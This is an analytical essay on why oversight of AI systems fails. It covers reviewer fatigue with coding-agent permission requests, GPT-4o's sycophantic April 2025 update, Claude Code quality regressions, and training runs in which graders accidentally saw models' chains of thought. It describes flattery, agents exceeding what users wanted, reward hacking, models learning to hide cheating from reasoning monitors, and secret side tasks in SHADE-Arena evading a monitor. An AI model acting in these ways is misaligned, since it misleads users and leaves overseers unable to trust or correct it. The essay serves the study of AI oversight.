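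Permission requests from coding agents have a similar effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Testing for carelessness requires inserting a request that a careful person would refuse.

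Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

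Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic alternative, uses a second model to check each action that could do real harm. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Having a tester check every command as well would have raised the total only to 943, so a human check at that level of attention adds almost nothing to the automatic one.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. People also did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where those who approved actions one at a time refused about 60% of the ones that went beyond what the agent should have done. Each person saw seven such actions in one sitting, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of routine ones. Real danger is even rarer in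 ordinary use, and its rarity is probably a large part of the problem.

Many users have stopped answering permission requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed decision.

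The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. If a tool learns from past approvals and treats each click as a sign of trust, a tired user who approves everything will cause it to ask for approval even less often, even if the user never meant to give it more freedom.

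### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favorable picture of people who let agents run. New users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the agent's work between an instruction and the next time it stops. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting, with experience, from approving each step in advance to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong.

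That explanation is reasonable, but the data also fit others. Users who no longer get permission requests can't object by refusing one, so they would interrupt more even if they were no more watchful. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), which does sound like supervision. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start. The data also don't show how many serious mistakes either group missed.

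Approving every step also gets harder as tasks grow. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a single instruction to Claude Code set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent's own questions matter more on complex work. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

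### When fewer interruptions are safer

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking for review of every action can let more dangerous actions through than asking about fewer. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. An automatic guard scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request until reliability reached 20%.

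Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% cut that to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired. With a reviewer who could handle 50 requests before tiring, the best share to send rose to 72%, and 22% of dangerous actions got through instead of 39%. Sending less than the best share was also worse, because the guard then approved dangerous actions by itself.

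Turan assumed the fatigue, so the simulation can't show that people tire in this way. About two thirds of the test actions also needed review, far more than in ordinary work. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest a bigger problem, which is that reducing interruptions has limited benefit if people don't think about those that remain. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh. Sparing them 50 routine requests might have raised their success rate from 5% to 17%, but they would still have missed about five dangerous commands out of six.

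It also matters who decides which approval requests remain. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared approving actions one at a time with letting people write their own rules for what an agent could do. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than one-at-a-time approval (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). Only 16 participants were in the group that wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result is still evidence against simply replacing approval requests with a settings page.

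Auto mode uses a model to make the choice instead. Its first stage quickly blocks anything doubtful, and a second stage reconsiders only what the first has blocked. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked in tests from 8.5% to 0.4%, but that the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The testers' results suggest that few people keep up such careful review for long. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to systems in use.

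People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, such as how a feature should look, but a person who asks for a different design has at least read the plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to approving each action, along with flagging actions that cannot be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions from its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day and stopped only for irreversible ones would stop about eight times, few enough for a person to consider each one properly. But an agent that wrongly treats an action as reversible will not stop to ask.

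An agent can depart from a good plan after a reviewer approves it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do, so someone also has to check the result against the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the work they approve. An engineer waiting for an agent to finish does benefit, because refusing a request delays the engineer's own work.

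Companies could also use the method of Anthropic's experiment to measure their own reviewers' attention. A company could plant fake dangerous requests that can't run and count how many reviewers refuse them. The fakes would add to the number of requests, so the company would have to use them sparingly.

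## Changes that passed review separately and failed together: ChatGPT and Claude Code

A reviewer who examines one change at a time can miss a fault that appears only when several changes are combined. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published post-mortems of failures like this, covering what happened, why nobody caught it and what will change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the model that ChatGPT used by default. On April 24 and 25 OpenAI released a new version that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers prepare such an update by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them into one model. The combined model then goes through several checks:

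- Automatic tests score it on mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Experienced staff talk to it at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks", to find problems that the tests miss.
- Safety tests, which can block a launch, mostly cover harm that a malicious user might do. They also cover sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.
- For the most capable models, staff check for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behavior.
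- A small number of users get the new model in an A/B test, and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of users who still have the old one.

The April model combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, so training favored replies that people liked. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

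An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training scores every reply for quality, with a weight of 10, and that three changes each add a signal for user approval, with a weight of 3. An honest reply gets 9 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 6 for quality and 9 for approval.

| Approval signals added | Score of honest reply | Score of flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
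| None | 90 | 60 |
| One | 105 | 87 |
| Two | 120 | 114 |
| Three | 135 | 141 |

Any one or two of the changes would pass, because the honest reply still wins. With all three, training starts to favor flattery. A test that records only which reply wins shows no difference until the third change, but a team that tracked the margin would see it shrink from 30 to 18 to 6.

The real changes were less alike than this, and the combination may not have mattered so much. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a simpler explanation. It reports that OpenAI's teams examined the parts of the update and found that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. If so, one part caused most of the harm. Results for the model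 with one change left out would help to settle the question, but OpenAI's post-mortem gives none.

### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI tested the combined model as well as its parts, so the interaction between the parts can explain how the fault arose but not why testing missed it. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

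The A/B test made matters worse because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. A model trained that way will tend to do well on such a test whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

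Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody raised the discussion as a formal objection at the launch meeting. Either way, the people deciding heard about some of the testers' unease, and they launched because the numbers were good. This was mainly the last of the four ways oversight can fail, in which someone hears a warning and doesn't act on it.

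Users began complaining at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving acceptably. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback did not end the problem, because the late-March version OpenAI returned to, called GG, was also sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. This fits a slow build-up across updates, like the shrinking margin in the example above, better than a sudden fault in one release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having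 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in general use for only about four days, so most of those cases probably involved other versions.

OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the metrics look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, better A/B tests, an early trial with volunteers for some updates, and public notes on the known limitations of even small updates. The first promise matters most, because only it would have changed the decision on the evidence OpenAI already had. It is also the hardest to keep. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

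### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces more than a month of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes in the software and instructions around the model. None of the changes involved new training, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In force | Models | Who met it |
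|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users of the new prompt |

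Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared to freeze. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent on most tasks, and the company judged that a good trade. Users disagreed, and after a month Anthropic came to agree with them. It had announced the change in the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. The reviewers had measured the loss in intelligence and accepted it, so they had not missed anything here.

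The March 26 change did contain a mistake. Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it took each earlier step. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, so that the next message takes less computation. They discard the cache after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after an hour, the servers would have to process the conversation again anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning at that point to leave less to process.

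The software should have done this once, but after one idle hour it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. As Claude kept working, it had less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made the cached copies useless. Anthropic believes this explains seemingly unrelated complaints from users who were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

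The third change was an instruction for Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Anthropic found that the instruction hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes".

Only two of the three changes, the lower effort and the reasoning bug, were in force at the same time, for 12 days, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the three as overlapping. During those days, one user might have both problems and another only one, while a user who had chosen high effort and never took a long break would have neither. After April 10 there were six days with none of the three faults, and then the length limits took effect.

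### What the reasoning bug got past

Before release, the change that contained the bug had passed:

- several code reviews by people;
- automated code reviews;
- unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately;
- end-to-end tests, which run the whole program on a task;
- automated verification; and
- use by Anthropic's own staff.

The bug was hard to find because it depended on three systems at once: the part of Claude Code that manages conversations, the API, and the feature that lets Claude reason at length. It also appeared only in sessions that had been left idle for an hour. A test that starts a new session, runs a task and finishes never meets that condition.

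Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from the people looking for it. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff failed to reproduce it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

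Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the changes that had caused the trouble. With access to all the code repositories it needed, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic responded by letting the reviewer read more repositories, which is sensible for a fault that lies between systems. But the test covered only one bug, in a change Anthropic already knew was faulty, and Anthropic doesn't report the number of false alarms. It also gives no result for Opus 4.7 without the extra code, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added context and how much from the newer model.

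The length limits had also passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop that small is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of coding tasks and a new prompt lowers this to 67%. With 500 evaluation runs on each prompt, chance typically shifts the difference by about 3 points, as much as the drop. A team would need about 3,800 runs on each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold. Using the same tasks for both prompts reduces that number, but a small test would still often miss the drop.

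### Three server bugs in August 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem earlier. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its models. One, introduced on August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, and the share of misdirected requests began to rise. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

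The routing error affected few requests until the routine change on August 29 made it about 20 times as common. A reviewer who checked that change against every other known change would still have passed it, because nobody yet knew the routing error existed.

Another bug surfaced when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a fault that occasionally dropped the most likely next word. They took it out in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper bug in a shortcut for picking likely words, and some models began to choose words badly. The remaining bug, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

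Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the engineers had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes. On September 9, Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs as resolved and said the search for others was continuing. The post-mortem published eight days later described three bugs.

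Afterwards Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on the systems customers use. The following spring, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The earlier promises concerned the servers, but the new faults were in Claude Code, so a test that sent questions directly to the models through the API would not have detected them.

### Why the complaints looked like noise

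Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March, but found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Suppose, for example, that 1% of users complain on a normal day, and that a fault triples the rate among the 10% of users it affects. The overall rate rises to only 1.2%, which nobody looking at the total will notice if normal days range from 0.8% to 1.3%.

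When there are several faults at once, users also report different problems. One finds the agent forgetful, another finds it shallow, and a third runs out of usage by midday. A support team that sorts reports by symptom will split these into three small groups. Sorting them by what the users had in common, such as the software version or a long break in the session, would put the complaints caused by the reasoning bug together.

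Some users did this kind of work themselves. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News by going through the known changes one by one. He wrote that hiding the reasoning on screen did not affect the reasoning itself, and that Anthropic had "evaluated both carefully" when it made two changes to how long the model thinks. That may well have been true of each change, but his explanation left out the bug that was deleting the model's reasoning at the time, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

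Users tended to assume the decline had a single cause. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and secretly rationing it, which the company denied. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong, and that some customers felt "gaslit" and canceled their subscriptions. Complaints are one of the few ways to find faults like these, and dismissing them discourages people from reporting more.

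### What each remedy would have caught

After these incidents, the companies promised more testing, slower releases and more staff use of the public product. The table shows how well the main remedies would probably have worked against three of the faults. It leaves out the lower reasoning effort because Anthropic knew its effects and chose it anyway.

| Remedy | Main cost | GPT-4o's flattery | Reasoning bug | Length limits |
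|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing changes one at a time | Extra tests, and sometimes extra training | Only with a test for flattery | Only with a test of resumed sessions | Yes |
| Gradual rollout | Slower release, more versions in use | Fewer users affected | Probably | Probably not |
| Waiting period | Delay, while other changes pile up | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| Staff using the public build | Less testing of new features | No | Not by itself | No |

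To find faults that arise only from a combination of changes, removing changes one at a time works better than adding them one at a time. In the flattery example, adding any one signal to the old model looks safe, but the flattery disappears when any one signal is removed from the finished model. For n changes, this method takes n extra tests, far fewer than the number of pairs. It fails when two changes can each cause the same fault alone, because removing either leaves the other in place.

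Removing a single change to test its effect takes far more work for some changes than for others. Anthropic can remove a line from a system prompt in seconds and then only has to run the tests, so it can do this for every prompt change. To remove one change from GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to repeat part of the training. It would probably do that only for the few changes that look most likely to interact with others, such as a new reward signal.

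A gradual rollout limits the harm and lets the company compare users who have the change with those who don't. In the complaints example, the 1.2% rate stands out if the company compares it with the 1.0% rate among users without the change on the same day. About 43,000 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Engineers might have found the reasoning bug without any complaints. The change was supposed to save processing, but the bug made affected sessions cost more, so comparing costs between the two groups would probably have exposed it within days.

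Random rollouts can also test combinations directly. If a company gives change A to a random half of users, and independently gives B to a random half, about a quarter of users have both changes and a quarter have neither. The effect of the combination, beyond what each change does alone, is

interaction = (rate with both − rate with A only) − (rate with B only − rate with neither)

If 1.0% of users with neither change complain, 1.1% with either change alone, and 1.8% with both, each change alone looks almost harmless. But adding the second change raises complaints by 0.7 percentage points when the first is present and by only 0.1 when it is absent, so the interaction is 0.6 points. This comparison works for many changes at once, because a quarter of users still get both changes in any given pair. However, 40 changes make 780 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 39 of them would look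 suspicious by chance. The method also finds only effects that the company measures. OpenAI's A/B test was a small rollout, and by its measures the flattery was an improvement.

Partial rollouts leave people using many different versions, a drawback that is easy to overlook. Software teams control these rollouts with feature flags, which turn a change on for some users and off for others. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations. The two experiments that hid the reasoning bug were partial rollouts.

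OpenAI's Codex team faced the same problem in autumn 2025, when users reported that the coding agent had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team's investigation found a combination of shifts in behavior and smaller faults, rather than one large cause. The team moved all OpenAI staff to the public setup, removed more than 60 feature flags, planned to remove 80 more, and re-reviewed over 100 past changes. A group of engineers worked only on the investigation for a week. Better user reports helped most, because engineers could now trace a complaint to the exact conversation and the hardware that had handled it. One bug the team found made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

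In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch writes that the investigation still missed a bug OpenAI had released on October 1, which johnzfitch traced on January 8, 2026. Staff had been using the public setup for part of that time. Using the public version of Claude Code might not have exposed its reasoning bug either, because the display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions there too. Having staff use the public build is still worthwhile, because it removes faults that exist only in the staff version and differences that only confuse an investigation, but it can't replace reports from outside.

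A waiting period helps only if somebody is likely to notice the fault during it. Staff used the length limits for weeks without seeing the damage, so a few more weeks would hardly have helped. The public noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days, and the volunteer trial that OpenAI has promised might catch a similar fault if the volunteers include the kind of users who complained. The surrounding software also changes during the wait. At 40 changes a day, a change held back for ten working days is released into a product with 400 others that were added after it passed its tests.

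By October 2026 Anthropic had combined several of these remedies. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team reruns its automatic checks just before merging, on the latest version of the whole codebase with the new change included. This catches conflicts with changes that other people have merged since the review, if a test covers them. Changes then go to staff first and to the public gradually, and engineers can switch them off quickly.

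Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. The total number of reversals may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, reversals would have risen by 20%. The share also leaves out harmful changes the team has not yet reversed. The lower reasoning effort, for example, would not have counted for its first 34 days, although users began complaining soon after the release.

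People on the team now see less of the whole, and Anthropic's staff say nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Claude does most of the reading and also writes about 90% of the code. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) objects that a model reviewing its own code may miss the same problems it missed when writing it. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29. These are one person's records, and any second review might have found some of the same bugs. A fair test would give half the changes to a fresh copy of Claude and half to another model, then compare how many real bugs each found.

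## Training environments built faster than they could be checked

In spring 2026 Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could check them. The Claude Code faults were in the software and instructions around a finished model, so users ran into them and complained, but a training environment has no users to report its faults. A fault in one changes what the model learns, and the effect may appear months later in a different kind of task. One fault that got through exposed the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, to the rule that scored its work.

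### Why the scoring rule should not see the reasoning

A model that is about to cheat on a task often writes down its plan first in its chain of thought (CoT). In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more capable model as it worked on coding tasks in training. GPT-4o was much better at catching reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. Automatic monitoring of the reasoning can pick out the few runs that a person should review.

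A model's reasoning stays informative only while training doesn't reward the model for making it look good. Suppose a grader gives 10 points to a program that passes its tests and 3 to an honest attempt that fails some of them. It also reads the reasoning and gives 0 to any attempt that mentions cheating. A model that cheats to pass the tests therefore gets the 10 points only if it leaves the cheating out of its reasoning. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, so a grader meant to punish cheating teaches the model to hide it. If the grader cannot see the reasoning, the model may still learn to cheat, but hiding it earns no extra points, and a monitor can trace the problem to the faulty environment.

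OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (RL is reinforcement learning) gives this as the reason for the company's policy against grading chains of thought, and says that OpenAI's earlier experiments had shown the effect. The damage may be partly reversible, though a company would first have to know that its model needed repair. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers deliberately made models' reasoning less useful to a monitor, then used further training to restore much of the lost usefulness.

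### Repeated leaks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7, disclosed that a technical error had given scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. An episode is one attempt at a training task. The affected environments covered office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected the training of two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

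Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this had happened before. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. An older model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that the small error with Opus 4.6 should have prompted Anthropic to change its process, at least for this type of mistake.

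Anthropic wrote that it had previously believed almost all the sources of leaks were gone, "only to discover additional sources." The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August estimates, which range from 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview, and describes them all as lower bounds. The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% reported in April, perhaps because the August figures count only leaked episodes that Anthropic trained on.

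Leaked reasoning does not always affect the score. A rule that checks only whether a spreadsheet is in the right folder gives the same result whatever the model wrote beforehand. But at Anthropic, the scoring code exposed to the reasoning sometimes included preference models, which rate how good a response is, and the reasoning could easily change their ratings.

In April Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it had a worrying result from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate was about 3.8%, up from roughly zero for earlier models. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the leaks had substantially damaged monitors' ability to read the model. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors,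 which could account for some of the increase in its success rate. To separate the effect of the leaks from that of greater capability, Anthropic would have to train a second version of the model without the leaks.

### What OpenAI found when it searched

In the same article that criticized Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI later announced that a new automatic scan of its training runs had found accidental grading in several released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI had a clear policy, and Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff worked hard to follow it, but the errors still reached one model after another until the company built the scan.

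OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability from accidentally grading models' reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Letting it see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to its scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unchanged, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It ran separate experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments graded more samples than the accident affected in any released model.

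Redwood's reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about things a model writes very rarely. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized it only in those episodes. That would be 15 in every million episodes (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model could learn to omit such remarks without changing its average monitorability, and OpenAI would lose a warning sign it had never noticed. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the training had suppressed something like this.

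Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake. New models train partly on the outputs of old ones and may inherit their habits. Grading only the final answers can also change the reasoning behind them. Either effect could matter more than the accidental grading. On this evidence, the accidents probably did little harm at OpenAI and may have done more at Anthropic. For oversight, it matters at least as much that both companies were trying to keep the reasoning away from their graders and trained several models before finding out that they had failed.

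### Would 100 samples have been enough?

Redwood uses the words "wildly speculate" to introduce its explanation for the repeated failures at Anthropic. It guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was directly responsible for ensuring that all the environments avoided it.

What Anthropic has published since then only partly supports the guess. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations in Anthropic's production environment stack, the software behind its training environments, and mentions messy code that had built up over time. The cause could therefore have been a few faults in shared software rather than many groups making the same mistake. Anthropic also had staff working on environment quality and an automatic review of every environment, so someone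 was responsible for the whole collection in some respects. However, in another case quoted by thezvi, poor communication between teams was one reason Anthropic trained on transcripts it had meant to exclude, and a misconfigured filter went unnoticed for several generations of models.

Redwood also says that a person reading 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring rule received would probably have caught the 8% leak. If a share p of episodes leak, the chance that n random samples contain no leak is

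chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

For 8% and 100 samples this is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For 0.01% it is about 99%. The same formula gives these results for the other leaks:

| Leak | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 0.5% | 58 |
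| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 6% | 110 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 24% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 76% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 82% | about 1,500 |
| Opus 4.6, the earlier small leak | less than 0.01% | at least 99% | at least 30,000 |

Redwood is therefore right about Mythos Preview. Its claim that a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the problem earlier, in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, is weaker. In a later review, Redwood put the share at 8% for all three models, but Anthropic's August estimate for Opus 4.6 is only 0.2%. At 0.2%, a check of 100 samples would miss the leak about four times in five. The check would very likely have caught the error once Mythos Preview was in training, but probably not soon enough to keep it out of that model entirely.

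The formula also assumes that the reader knows what to look for. A reader who recognized only half of the leaks would still have a 98% chance of catching a leak that occurs in 8% of samples after reading 100 of them. But someone who has never heard that the reasoning is supposed to be hidden will miss the leak however many samples they read. Redwood attaches the same condition to its claim, and the confusion over Opus 4 suggests that the condition was not always met.

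Because leaks come from particular environments, a company would learn more by reading one episode from each environment than by reading extra episodes at random. Suppose it has 5,000 environments that supply equal numbers of episodes, and 10 of them always leak. Then 0.2% of episodes leak, and 100 random samples would probably include none of them. Reading one episode from every environment would reveal all 10, but at two minutes each this would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

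A computer can do most of this. Redwood Research suggests taking the record of an episode, changing only the reasoning, and scoring it again. If the score changes, the scoring rule must have access to the reasoning. Some graders give slightly different scores to the same work each time, so a weak influence could be hard to detect. Redwood estimates that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks. A company whose code had become hard to follow might need longer, but even ten times as much work would be modest for a fault that affected several models.

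Preventing the leak is better still. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), lists hiding the reasoning by default and putting tripwires in graders among the company's fixes. Hiding the reasoning by default means prevention no longer depends on every environment builder remembering the rule. Anthropic aims to bring leaks below 0.1% of episodes with its new controls, according to a news article carried by Webull. Confirming that with 95% confidence would require checking about 3,000 randomly sampled episodes and finding no leaks.

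### The April freeze

The leak was one sign of a wider backlog. Anthropic had been expanding its checks since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it noticed only late in training. It had gone from using a few automatic classifiers to running an automated review of every environment, before and during training.

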